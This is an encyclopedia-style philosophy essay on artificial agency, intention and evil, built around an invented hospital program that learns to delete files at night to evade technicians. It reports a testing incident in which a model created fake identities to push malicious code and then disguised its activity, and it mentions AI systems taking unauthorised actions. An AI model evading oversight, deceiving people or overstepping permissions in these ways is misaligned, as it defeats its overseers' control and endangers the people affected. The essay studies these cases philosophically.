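# Artificial agency, intention and the problem of evil

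## What counts as an agent, an intention and an evil

Artificial agency is the capacity of something people have made, such as a robot or a computer program, to act in its own right. Philosophers disagree about whether any artefact has this capacity, whether one could ever form an intention, and who is responsible when one does harm. Because humans are the creators of artefacts, this dispute is related to the problem of evil, a much older dispute in the philosophy of religion about how a good creator can permit evil that it knows of and could prevent.

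In an invented example that raises all these issues, a hospital runs a program that must keep more than 20% of its storage free. The program learns which files staff use least by tracking how often they open each one. When space runs short, it deletes backup scans that nobody has opened for a year. One of these backups is the only good copy of a scan, because the original has become corrupted. A doctor treats a patient without the scan, and the patient suffers serious harm.

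The story has two versions. In version A, the program follows its rule and deletes the scan because free space has fallen to the limit and the scan is among the least used files. In version B, the program has also learned that technicians restore the files it deletes by day but not those it deletes at night, so it deletes at night. Nobody wrote an instruction about the time of day. In both versions, the program deletes the same scan and the same patient comes to harm.

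The case raises a number of questions:

- Did the program do something, or did something merely happen inside it?
- Did it intend to delete the scan, and in version B did it intend to get round the technicians?
- Would it matter if the program were aware of what it was doing, or felt anything about it?
- Who is to blame: the program, its programmers, the hospital that installed it, or nobody?
- Does the harm belong with crimes, with floods, or in a class of its own?
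- Can the makers defend having built a thing that was able to do this?

A reported incident makes Version B more plausible. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts a disclosure by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute about Anthropic's model Mythos 5. During cyber-security testing, the model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to get one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats the episode as anecdotal evidence that such systems pursue goals nobody programmed into them because those goals help them achieve the programmed ones.

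### Agents, patients and moral agents

An agent is a thing that can act, so what counts as an agent depends on what counts as acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins with a very broad sense, in which any two things that change each other act on each other. In this sense agency is nearly everywhere, and even a leaking roof is an agent. A more useful minimum is that an agent starts changes in its environment rather than only undergoing them, which includes the storage program but not the disk it wipes.

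Many philosophers reserve the word "agent" for beings that act intentionally. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma counts dogs as agents but not trees, because a tree's leaves grow without any act by the tree. On his account, only people are rational agents, because only they deliberate on reasons.

In the technical sense used here, a patient is whatever an action is done to. *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, by Floridi and Sanders, describes an action as a process that an agent initiates and to which a patient reacts. A moral patient is something that others can wrong or benefit for its own sake. *Artificial Moral Patients*, by Nye and Yoldas, defines a moral patient as something to which we can have duties not to do harm and to do good. The sick person in the example is a moral patient. Most people would say the scan is not,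 since its loss matters only through its effect on somebody. Floridi and Sanders's "information ethics" is broader, and takes data entities, not only living things, as its basic objects of concern.

A moral agent is an agent whose acts people can sensibly judge as morally good or evil. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, lists eight notions that go by this name, from having moral obligations to being answerable to others, and observes that an agent could seemingly meet at least some of them without meeting others. She requires a moral agent to be able to act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Toddlers are therefore agents but not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Himma also includes accountability in the definition. *Artificial agents and their moral nature* argues that moral agents need not have free will, mental states or responsibility.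 People may therefore agree on every fact about the storage program and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent, because they define the term differently.

### Responsibility and autonomy

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it helped to bring the outcome about. The program is causally responsible for the loss of the scan in both versions. Moral responsibility, which means deserving praise or blame, requires more. *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (Coeckelbergh, 2009) traces most theories of moral responsibility back to two conditions in Aristotle: the agent acted freely and knew what it was doing.

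He illustrates the gap between the two kinds of responsibility with a speed bump, which slows drivers down although nobody holds it responsible for slowing them. With some imagination one can say that a planner delegated an intention to the bump, but this does not give the bump an intention of its own. It also does not make the planner responsible for everything the bump causes, since artefacts can always have effects that no designer expected. The storage program makes this difficulty worse, because in version B the way the program itself works is unexpected.

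There may then be no one to blame. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon describes cases in which people have strong evidence that a machine caused a harm and feel the urge to punish, but find no appropriate human target. These cases are called "retribution gaps". Fourie points to incidents, reported by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which AI systems took unauthorised and sometimes illegal actions. He writes that nobody has ascribed those actions to any particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the tests. This does not prove that nobody can be blamed. A hospital that let a program erase medical records with no check on the originals would look negligent to most people, so the gap in this case may be smaller than it first appears.

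Autonomy also has two senses, which are easily confused. Tollon takes the distinction from the philosophers Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman. A system has operational autonomy, the engineering sense, if it can operate without substantive human control. Moral autonomy is the capacity to choose freely how one acts and to act for reasons one can claim as one's own. Johnson and Noorman hold that only moral autonomy grounds moral agency. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) replace Floridi and Sanders's term "autonomy" with "independence" to avoid this confusion.

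Both versions of the program have operational autonomy, since no one approves each deletion. Version B also works around the technicians by adjusting its timing to what has worked. An observer might take this for self-government, but nothing in the story establishes that the program chose freely, or that it could have weighed the patient's interests and declined to delete.

### Intentions and evils

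An intention is a commitment to an aim or a course of action, and it guides planning and conduct. Philosophers use "intentionality" for a different property, that of being about something, which beliefs, desires and sentences have. The sentence "the scan is a year old" is about the scan but commits nobody to anything. The storage program keeps a record of each file, and the record is about the file in at least a thin sense, but this does not show that the program intends anything.

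Writers on machines do not always use "intentionality" in the same sense. According to Tollon, Johnson grants computer systems a kind of intentionality, meaning that designers have built their own purposes into how the systems work. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) uses the word to mean the ability to act for reasons. A claim that a program "has intentionality" may therefore be about its symbols, its design or its reasons.

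In its narrow sense, "evil" expresses the gravest moral condemnation of an act or a character, and usually presupposes that someone is culpable. Philosophers also use the word more widely, for serious harm of any origin. They distinguish moral evil, for which a responsible agent is to blame, such as torture, from natural evil, which no responsible agent brought about, such as an earthquake.

Floridi and Sanders define natural evil as whatever evil human beings do not initiate and cannot prevent, defuse or control. This class shrinks as technology advances, because a famine that a society could have stopped no longer counts as natural evil. They also note that natural and moral evil can mix. A healthy person who unknowingly carries a disease acts much like a natural cause, and a natural disaster can do its damage through someone's negligence.

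How we classify the hospital case depends on where we draw the boundary. Suppose everyone involved took reasonable care. Then no responsible agent is to blame, and by the simpler definition the patient's injury is a natural evil, like a flood. Floridi and Sanders's definition rules this out because people installed the program and could have stopped it. They propose a further category for such harms, artificial evil. Their proposal rests on the view that an action is evil because of the severe and unnecessary damage it does, or can do, to its "patient", meaning whatever it affects, and they judge the agent only derivatively.

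### Whether agency needs a mind

On the standard view of agency, an agent must have mental states that cause what it does. Roughly, an event is an intentional action if it is caused in the right way by beliefs, desires or intentions that make sense of it from the agent's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar was unintentional, but it is still something the person did, because it came about through the intentional act of turning on the light. On this view, the storage program acted only if it intended something. If it intentionally deleted the scan, then harming the patient was also something it did, though not its aim.

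*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) gives a two-part test for whether a mental state causes an action or merely accompanies it. Without the state, the person would not perform the action; with it, the person would also perform the action in other similar circumstances. For example, an intention to vote "yes" passes the test when it explains why a committee member's arm goes up at the right moment.

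Version B can meet a test of this form. If what the program has learned about the technicians is removed and the rest is held fixed, it no longer favours the night. If the learned state is left in place on another evening when the disks are nearly full, it deletes at night again. But version A also has a state that passes, the reading that free space has reached the limit, and few people would call that reading a belief. The main question is therefore what makes an inner state a mental one. Johnson holds that machines have no mental states and so cannot be moral agents. According to the encyclopedia, there is no obvious obstacle to ascribing beliefs and desires to machines on an instrumentalist account, which allows talk of them wherever it predicts behaviour well. Realists about mental states require inner states with the right representational content, and on their view it is far from obvious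 whether machines have beliefs and desires.

On the non-standard view, agency does not require mental states. In later work that Behdadi and Munthe summarise, Floridi and Sanders require three things even of a moral agent: it interacts with its environment, it can change its own state without an immediate outside stimulus, and it can alter how it does so in light of what happens. Version B seems to qualify. Version A is harder to classify, and the answer depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features included in a description of the program.

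A definition of agency can drop the mental requirement and still exclude machines. The encyclopedia describes Barandiaran and colleagues' account of "minimal agency", which counts bacteria as agents although they have no mental representations. The account instead requires an agent to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings and maintain itself through metabolism. No storage program maintains itself this way, so none qualifies as an agent.

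The main argument for the non-standard view is that nobody can look directly into another's mind, and people credit one another with moral agency based on what they observe. Floridi and Sanders conclude that a theory should not require privileged access to mental states, which nobody can guarantee in practice. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a thing can be necessary and also hard to detect. Doctors diagnosed infections from symptoms long before anyone could see a microbe. Against the non-standard view, Johnson and her co-author Keith Miller compare a traffic light with an officer directing traffic, who performs the same function but is not morally the same. The comparison shows that performing the same function in one task is not enough for moral agency. It leaves open whether a machine that matched the officer in every part of life would still lack something.

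Behdadi and Munthe think the dispute has limited practical relevance, and would rather ask how far people should include machines in practices such as holding one another responsible. The hospital could follow that advice, but its managers would still need reasons to include the program or leave it out, and the program's capabilities are an obvious source of them.

### Three ways of attributing values to a machine

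Saying that a machine "has values" can mean that some ends matter to it and guide its conduct. It can also mean that people judge its acts to be morally good or bad, or that the machine itself has value for its own sake, as a moral patient does, beyond its usefulness to its owners. Coeckelbergh sorts earlier attempts to call artefacts "moral" in much the same way, according to whether they appeal to the minds of artefacts, what artefacts do, or the worth people give them. He objects that valuing an object is no reason to hold it responsible for anything.

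The hospital case shows how the three differ. A follower of Floridi and Sanders may call the deletion in version A evil, because it did severe and unnecessary damage, and still say that the program has no values. An engineer explaining version B may say that the program values free space and "prefers" permanent deletions. She has then credited it with values, at least as a manner of speaking, without judging its acts to be wicked, and she can put all the blame on the people who gave it access to medical records. She can also erase the program with a clear conscience, since nothing she has said implies that it can be wronged.

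Whether the program matters for its own sake is a further question. If it could suffer, its makers would owe it some consideration before shutting it down, even if it valued nothing beyond its own comfort and nobody judged the deletions it made to be evil. In the same way, people can wrong a newborn child, although nobody judges the child's acts as good or evil.

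## How the chosen level of abstraction changes what counts as an agent

A nurse who has watched the storage program for some months sees old files disappear, mostly at night, while an engineer reading its code sees a list of numbers and a fixed rule for updating them. According to the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders, nobody can say whether the program is an agent without first choosing between such descriptions, so the nurse may be right to call it an agent and the engineer right to deny that it is one.

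Floridi and Sanders's method of abstraction comes from formal methods, a branch of computer science that uses discrete mathematics to specify what a system does. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), they present it as a tool for philosophy in general and apply it to agency, Turing's test for machine intelligence and quantum observation, among other topics.

### From observables to levels

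The method starts with a typed variable, which is a name together with the set of values it may take. A variable called "light" might have the type {red, amber, green}. A typed variable becomes an observable once someone states which feature of the world it represents, so one typed variable can yield several observables. Researchers in Oxford and Rome might both use a variable *h* for a person's height and let it take any rational number. If those in Oxford measure in feet and those in Rome in metres, they share a typed variable but have different observables.

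Choosing a type means deciding what to ignore. Three colours are enough to describe a traffic light in Rome, but in Oxford red and amber are lit together for part of the cycle, so the type needs a fourth value. Neither type includes how bright the lamp is or how long it has been on.

A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. A wine merchant cares about maker, region, vintage and price, while a taster cares about colour, acidity and fruit. They are considering the same bottle at different levels, and neither is wrong. A level that includes all the observables of another and adds more is the lower, or more concrete, of the two.

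Some values and combinations of values never occur. A person's height is always between 0 and 9 feet, and the four lights at a working crossroads are never all green. A system's behaviour at a given level of abstraction is the condition, or predicate, that holds for exactly the combinations of values the system can produce.

Suppose an observer of the hospital program uses three observables: whether space is ample or short, whether the program is deleting, and whether it is day or night. These allow eight combinations. Version A never deletes while space is ample, which leaves six. Version B, once it has learned about the technicians, also never deletes by day, which leaves five. An observer who ignores the time of day cannot tell the two versions apart, because at that level of abstraction they behave identically.

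A gradient of abstractions links several levels. It pairs observations at one level with observations at another, as when "red" at one level corresponds to a band of wavelengths at a lower one. The levels must also be consistent. If *P* is the behaviour at the more abstract level, *Q* the behaviour at the more concrete level and *R* the relation that pairs their observations, then:

Q(c) ⇒ ∃a (R(a, c) ∧ P(a))

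Whenever an observation can occur at the concrete level, a corresponding observation can occur at the abstract level. Any constraint that holds at the abstract level therefore also holds at the concrete level. For example, if the program never deletes while space is ample, a description that also includes the hour cannot contain a case where it does. Each level in a nested gradient refines the one above it, while the levels in a disjoint gradient have no observables in common and complement one another.

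Leaving observables out can make a system look less predictable than it is. Floridi and Sanders imagine a spectator who can see which column of a chessboard each piece occupies but not which row. A rook that moves along its column seems to stand still, and captures seem to happen at random. A second spectator sees only the rows and is just as puzzled. Together they can reconstruct the whole game, and the captures no longer seem random.

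### Three conditions for agency

To apply the method to agents, Floridi and Sanders treat a system as a set of states and a set of transitions between them. A transition is external if it takes input from the environment or produces output, and internal if it does neither. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), their main paper on the subject, sets out the three criteria that Behdadi and Munthe summarise, each of which a system meets or fails at a given level:

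- **Interactivity:** at least one of the system's transitions is external.
- **Autonomy:** at least one transition is internal, so the system has at least two states and can change state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** interaction can change the transition rules themselves. In the same state and with the same input, the system may act differently on two occasions because of what happened in between.

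A rock observed for ten seconds from ten metres away meets none of the three criteria for agency. But it erodes over centuries, and it absorbs heat by day and releases it at night, so it is interactive at a level of abstraction that includes these changes.

Adding observables can make a system count as an agent, and adding more can make it stop counting as one. Floridi and Sanders's example is a paint whose electrical properties change when the structure beneath it vibrates dangerously. An observer who measures only the electrical properties sees no cause for the changes, so the paint seems autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptive. If she also measures the vibrations, the paint meets all three criteria and counts as an agent. If she then adds a model of how the paint works, she can see that each change follows directly from the input, and the paint no longer counts as an agent.

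Floridi and Sanders call a pendulum autonomous at a level of abstraction that ignores gravity and air resistance, adaptive once the level includes air resistance, and interactive once it includes the whistling sound the pendulum makes in the air. By then it seems to meet all three criteria for agency, yet few people would call it an agent. Floridi maintains that most things, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, are not agents at any level. A defender could exclude the pendulum by saying that it never really adapts, because air resistance slows it according to a fixed law, but this would also exclude learning machines, which follow fixed rules too.

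### MENACE and the storage program

Floridi and Sanders's fullest example is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads and described in 1961. It has a box for each of the roughly 300 positions it may have to move from, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the open squares. The operator decides each move by picking a bead at random from the box for the current position. If MENACE loses, the operator removes the beads it played in that game. If the game is a draw, she doubles them, and if MENACE wins, she puts back four for each one played. Losing moves become rarer, and after enough games MENACE stops losing.

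The table compares MENACE with version B of the hospital program.

| System and observer | Interactivity | Autonomy | Adaptability | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MENACE, seen by a user who watches many games | Met: it answers the opponent's moves | Met: the board does not fix its reply | Met: its play improves | Yes |
| MENACE, seen by an engineer who also knows the beads and the update rule | Met | Met | Lost: one fixed rule covers every game | No |
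| Version B, seen by staff who watch files come and go for months | Met: it responds as the disks fill | Met: it deletes when nobody has given a command | Met: its deletions move to the night | Yes |
| Version B, seen by an engineer who also knows its records and the update rule | Met | Met, if its clock is part of the program: files grow old while nobody touches them | Lost: one fixed rule turns records into deletions | No |

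Both systems lose adaptability for the same reason. For MENACE's user, the state is the position on the board. The odds of each reply to a given position shift over the weeks, so the rule appears to change. For the engineer, the state also includes the beads. The rule for drawing and restocking them is the same in every game, so the user has mistaken a change in the state for a change in the rule. In version B, the record of which deletions the technicians reversed has the same role as the beads.

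Floridi and Sanders likewise conclude that, to anyone who can see the code, all software that learns is simply following rules. This would hold even for a program whose state is billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, because the test is only whether the numbers are among the observables.

An observer who watches MENACE play only one game cannot see that its play changes, so they will find it interactive and autonomous but not adaptive.

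Two of these verdicts are open to question. MENACE moves only on its turn, so it is hard to see how it changes state without a stimulus. Floridi and Sanders seem to count it as autonomous because its replies can't be predicted from the board. Unpredictability is a different property, and it can result from leaving observables out, as the chess example shows. Floridi also remarks that when a system stores its rules in state the observer can see, adaptability may follow from the other two criteria. MENACE's beads look like such a stored rule. If the remark is right, the engineer should regard MENACE as an agent too.

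Version A also looks adaptive to someone who sees only deletions. When a department stops using its old letters, version A starts deleting letters instead of scans, which looks like a change of rule. An administrator who can see how often staff open each file, but not the rest of the code, would realise that version A has always deleted the least used files. She still could not explain why version B now waits until night, so at her level version B is an agent and version A is not. Someone who sees only deletions would count both versions as agents, and someone who sees everything would count neither.

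### Good and evil as a threshold

To count as a moral agent, a system must also be capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two figures, H and W, through a hospital security camera. Both record facts about a patient, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures based on earlier successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other a machine, but the camera does not show which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

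The example shows that these observables cannot separate people from machines, but it leaves open whether a morally relevant one could. An opponent will say that the dispute is over what H and W understand about what they are doing, which the camera does not capture.

Judging a moral agent requires a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables at a level of abstraction and returns a single value. People agree beforehand on a tolerance, the highest value they will accept. According to *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, an agent is good if all its actions keep the value within the tolerance, and evil if any action pushes the value above it.

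For an email filter, the function could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being, it could be the distance between the actual and desired levels. Even MENACE can be evil if a company sells a game that runs on it. The function might then be the number of games MENACE needs to play before it stops losing, because customers will not buy a game they can beat too easily. "Evil" here means something much weaker than usual, although the term follows Floridi and Sanders's proposal to recognise a category of artificial evil.

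For the storage program, the hospital might count the deleted files that have no readable original and set the tolerance at zero. Both versions then become evil as soon as they delete the patient's scan. If the hospital tolerates one such loss in every ten thousand deletions, the program may remain good even though the patient suffers the same harm. At a level of abstraction whose only observable is free space, the program never violates the threshold. The verdict depends mostly on what people choose to measure and how much they will accept. Floridi acknowledges that setting the tolerance takes human ethical judgement. The rule is also severe, since one violation makes an agent evil however well it acts before and afterwards.

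### Moral agents that nobody can blame

Floridi and Sanders use the threshold to separate moral accountability from moral responsibility, which people often treat as the same thing. An agent is accountable for a good or evil outcome if it is the source of that outcome, and responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. Oedipus tried hard not to kill his father but killed him anyway. On their account, he is the source of the evil, and so a moral agent, but he is not responsible for it. Search-and-rescue dogs are also accountable but not responsible, since they save lives while playing what is, for them, a game. The same is true of small children, whom parents correct even when they are too young to deserve blame.

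The hospital can therefore call the storage program a source of evil without scolding it. Floridi and Sanders compare correcting a machine to raising a river's banks after a flood, which nobody considers punishing the river. The measures they propose for harmful programs range from monitoring and modification to isolation from the network and, at the extreme, deletion without a backup. They note that antivirus software already offers similar options.

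One practical reason to separate accountability from blame is that a search for the one person behind a harm may fail, because teams write software under managers' instructions, use components of uncertain origin and maintain the result for years. If the program itself can be accountable, people can identify and correct the source of the harm before settling who is to blame.

It is doubtful whether this still amounts to moral agency. Brey (2014) finds that existing definitions tend to emphasise moral reasoning, responsibility, and others' expectation that the agent will meet moral standards. Semler's definition emphasises the first two. The storage program has at most a version of the last, since the hospital holds it to a threshold, and is accountable only in the thin sense that it can be the source of a harm. A faulty valve can also be the source of a harm, and engineers hold valves to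 tolerances. The program differs from the valve in meeting the three criteria for agency, so the whole account depends on those criteria identifying something of moral interest.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

The program is an agent for the nurse but not for the engineer because they use different observables. Anyone who uses the same observables must reach the same verdict, so if the engineer closed the code and watched the ward, she would have to agree with the nurse. The method therefore makes agency relative to the observables, not a matter of opinion. Speed is relative in the same way, since a passenger can be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track.

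Some facts also hold at every level of a nested gradient. MENACE loses less often than it did at first, even when the engineer opens the boxes. The consistency condition ensures that constraints on what a system does carry over to lower levels. It does not preserve the label "adaptive", which depends on where a description draws the line between state and rule. Someone who cares only about the machine's behavior does not need the label.

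It is harder to say which level to use when something counts as an agent at one level but not at another. Floridi argues that the choice isn't arbitrary, because people can rank levels by how informative and coherent they are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data. His paper *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2008) defends levels as a way of analysing things, as distinct from levels of organisation in the things themselves.

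The purpose of an investigation often determines which level of abstraction to use, so the choice is not arbitrary in those cases. A manager who wants to prevent another loss needs to know what the program deletes and when, and can work at the administrator's level. Someone investigating whether the programmers were careless needs to see the code.

But purpose can't guide the choice of level when the purpose is to find out whether the program is a moral agent, because one must already know which features matter to moral agency. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller raised this objection in 2008, according to *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026). In their view, morality already has its own level, with its own concepts and standards. Saying that moral agency expands or shrinks as the level changes assumes what needs proof.

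Floridi argues for the user's level on the grounds that most people who use software today cannot read its code. This is a good reason for users to describe programs by what they do, but a weaker reason to call programs agents, because it makes agency depend on how the software is licensed. If the hospital's supplier published the code, the program would run as before, but the argument for treating it as an agent would lose its main premise.

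### What the designer sees

Miller also co-wrote a reply that accepts the method but rejects the conclusion. In *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) ask whether a machine that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour. They compare two levels, the user's view and the designer's view, and distinguish machines by the kind of table that controls them. Such a table is like a list that pairs situations with responses, and it may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable.

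If the table cannot be modified, they argue, the designer can see a difference between the machine and a human being that the user may miss. Such a machine is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. A machine with a fully modifiable table might satisfy all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions and be capable of machine versions of learning and intentionality, but they argue that its designer would still have strong moral responsibility.

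Version A is close to the unmodifiable case because, although its counts change every day, it always turns them into deletions in the same way. Version B has changed its response to a given hour of the day, so at least its table is modifiable. A fully modifiable version could rewrite everything, including the 20% target. On this argument, the programmers are fully responsible for version A and remain strongly responsible for the others, however much the program has learned.

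This claim about designers is compatible with Floridi and Sanders's view, because calling the program accountable does not excuse the people who made it. The two sides disagree about whether the machine with an unmodifiable table is a moral agent, and the designer's view does not settle that. Some philosophers in the tradition of Hobbes expect science to describe a human being one day as a system of states and fixed rules. If they are right, a person will not be adaptive at that level either, but few people would conclude that nobody had ever been a moral agent. So a system's failure to count as an agent at the most detailed level cannot be enough to disqualify it.

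The argument about responsibility is stronger because it depends on what designers can do. The hospital's programmers could read the deletion rule before anyone installed it, and they could have added a check that the original was still readable. The nurse correctly describes the program as an agent, but this doesn't weaken the argument.

In *Luciano Floridi's Philosophy of Technology*, his preface to a volume of essays, Demir (2012) reports that Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf later added a third level for society's point of view, because artificial agents also affect society as a whole. The injured patient in the hospital case neither used nor designed the program, so a description limited to the user's and designer's points of view could easily leave her out.

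### Natural levels and real agents

In the same volume, Lucas's *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) attacks the method more directly. Lucas argues that no level of abstraction is natural, that Floridi and Sanders's examples are problematic, and that the level with their three criteria is too artificial and too simple to count as a natural characterisation of morality. According to Demir, Floridi replied that the chapter was based on serious misunderstandings and beyond repair. Demir thinks it gives readers a reason to re-examine the original arguments.

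Lucas's first claim is a weaker objection than he supposes. If no level is natural, neither is the one at which people ordinarily recognise each other as moral agents, so opponents of machine agency cannot appeal to it as the default. Floridi and Sanders could also reply that they wanted a useful level, not a natural one. The charge of excessive simplicity is more serious. Their criteria seem to count a pendulum as an agent, and the criteria distinguish version A from version B only at an intermediate level, even though version B's way of getting round the technicians is what makes people wonder about agency.

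Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, philosophers at the University of Tehran, make three objections, the first two of which are familiar. The first is that an action must have its source in the agent's mental states. The second is that such states may be necessary even though nobody can observe them directly. For example, a program that screens job applicants may make decisions with moral consequences without understanding anything about justice.

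Their third objection, to the method itself, is that Floridi moves from "at some level, x is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, and so counts as a moral agent" to "x really is a moral agent". Changing how one describes a thing does not change what it is. A self-driving car may look like a decision-maker at one level, but describing it that way does not give it a mind. They conclude that levels of abstraction help people organise what they know but cannot establish what kind of thing a machine is.

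Floridi and Sanders would agree with much of this. They concede that the idea of levels in reality may be untenable, and they defend levels only as a method of analysis. They could also deny making the inference, because on their view there is no fact about what "really" is an agent apart from every level. The objection works only if there is such a fact, which is what the two sides disagree about. But if, as this reply implies, "moral agent" only ever means "moral agent at this level", the claim that machines have joined the class of moral agents means less than people probably thought.

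Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also consider a defence on Floridi's behalf, that critics like them are simply attached to a human-centred picture of morality. They answer that they base the link between agency and mind on an analysis of action, and they distinguish having a moral role from being a moral agent. A device that prompts drivers to fasten their seat belts and an algorithm that removes racial or religious discrimination from lending both improve moral outcomes, but neither is a moral agent. This distinction would allow the hospital to monitor, correct or delete the storage program as a source of harm, which is most of what Floridi and Sanders wanted the word "accountable" to allow. It would not show whether the program has beliefs or intentions. To decide that, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri need a way to recognise a mental state in a machine, and they too will have to choose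 which of its features to observe.

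## What an intention is and whether an artefact can have one

Version B of the hospital program behaves as though it intends to get round the technicians. Whether it really intends this depends partly on what an intention is. An observer would look in the program for knowledge of what it is doing on Elizabeth Anscombe's account, a pair of mental states that cause the deletion on Donald Davidson's, and a commitment to a plan on Michael Bratman's.

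The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes three uses of the word "intention" and its related forms. A doctor may intend to write a report tomorrow, open a file with the intention of writing it, and type intentionally. Anscombe starts from intentional action, while Bratman starts from plans for the future.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason and not just any cause. A man asked why he is moving his arm up and down may answer that he is pumping water and, when asked why he is doing that, that he is filling the cistern of a house. The question still applies if he answers "for no particular reason". It does not apply if he answers "I was not aware I was doing that", which *Setiya on Intentional Action* (2009) quotes from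 Anscombe. On this account, an action is intentional only under the descriptions by which the agent knows it.

Anscombe explains this special kind of knowledge with the example of a shopper and a detective who follows him. The shopper carries a list of things to buy, and the detective lists what is in the shopper's basket. As Thompson (1998) puts it in *Intention*, the detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper by changing what is in the basket. An intention is like the shopper's list. The storage program has records of both sorts. It corrects its count of how often staff open each file to match what they do, but it changes the disk to match its list of files to delete. A thermostat also has both sorts, a temperature reading and a target, so having both can't be enough for an intention.

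To meet Anscombe's demand, an artefact would have to know what it was doing and why. An engineer could make version A print "deleted because free space fell to 20%", but she could also attach the same message to a program that deleted files at random. The message is evidence of a reason only if the program's behaviour depends on the condition stated in the message. Neither version has any record that the original scan is corrupted, so even if either version deleted the file intentionally, it did not intentionally destroy the only good copy.

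Anscombe's requirement may be too strict even for people. Davidson imagines a teacher who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies but isn't sure he is pressing hard enough. If ten legible copies come out, he seems to have made them intentionally, although he did not know he was doing so. A defender of Anscombe can reply that the teacher at least knew he was writing and trying to make copies. Nothing in the hospital case shows that the program knows even that much.

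### Davidson's causes

Davidson's early account explains an intentional action by a pro-attitude, such as wanting or valuing, and a belief. The agent favours actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. Together these states cause the action and justify it from the agent's point of view.

For an action to be intentional, the mental states behind it must cause it in the right way. The encyclopedia describes someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate. The intention makes him so nervous that he shakes, but he does not shake intentionally. Some philosophers think nobody will ever say what "the right way" is, while others look for an answer in kinds of guidance that also exist outside intentional action.

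The storage program could go wrong in the same way. If low free space made it search for old files so intensively that the disk overheated and failed, the scan would be destroyed. The program's target and records would have caused the loss, but it would not have deleted anything. In the actual story, the program picks the file and issues the command to delete it, so the causal path is ordinary. Davidson's account of intention depends on, but doesn't answer, the harder question of whether an artefact's 20% target is a pro-attitude and its usage count is a belief.

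Davidson later saw that his account also left out intentions formed before there is any action to explain, such as a person's intention to review a book she has not yet opened. He came to treat an intention as an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. Bratman objected that people can decide on one of two options without judging it better than the other, and he built his own theory around the purpose of decisions.

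### Bratman's plans

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) calls people "planning creatures". They settle matters in advance to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. Their plans are usually partial. Someone who decides on Monday to visit her sister on Saturday can leave the choice of train until Friday. She does not normally reconsider the visit each morning.

Intentions, unlike desires, have to be consistent with one another. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

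In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman gives intentions three characteristic roles, which also serve as marks for recognising them:

- **Finding means:** an agent who intends an end has to work out how to achieve it.
- **Filtering options:** the intention rules out other plans that would conflict with it.
- **Tracking success:** the agent watches whether the effort is working and adjusts it if it isn't.

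Bratman uses the marks to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. Di Nucci quotes his example in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children inside in order to terrorise the population and weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and knows that the explosion will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. After much worry, he has decided that destroying the plant is worth their deaths. Both bombers expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber intends their deaths.

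The marks distinguish the two bombers. Terror Bomber has to find out when the children will be in class, and he can't take any step that would lead the enemy to evacuate them. If he learns that the school is empty, he has to change his plan. Strategic Bomber doesn't have to do any of this. If the school closes for a holiday, he can bomb the plant as planned.

Bratman doesn't deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally, but he argues that a person can do something intentionally without intending it. In his example, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and aims at a target in each. She knows that the machines will shut down if she is about to hit both targets, but aiming at both is sensible because each shot is difficult. If she hits one target through skill, she hits it intentionally. But if that meant she had intended to hit it, she must equally have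 intended to hit the other, and she would have had two intentions that she knew could not both succeed. Bratman concludes that she intended only to try to hit each target. This distinction allows people to call an act "intentional" because they want to hold someone responsible, without misdescribing that person's mind. The hospital's lawyers might call the deletion intentional for a similar reason, but calling it that would not by itself show that the program had an intention.

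Di Nucci doubts that the two bombers differ in a way that matters morally. Bratman allows that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option. Di Nucci also asks where the difference in their intentions comes from if both men want to weaken the enemy and both believe that either killing children or destroying munitions would do so. Bratman can answer that it comes from the plan each has settled on, which affects what he will do if circumstances change. This would explain how their intentions differ without showing that the difference matters morally. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces a passage in which Bratman says that one can accept the distinction without supposing that it has so much moral weight.

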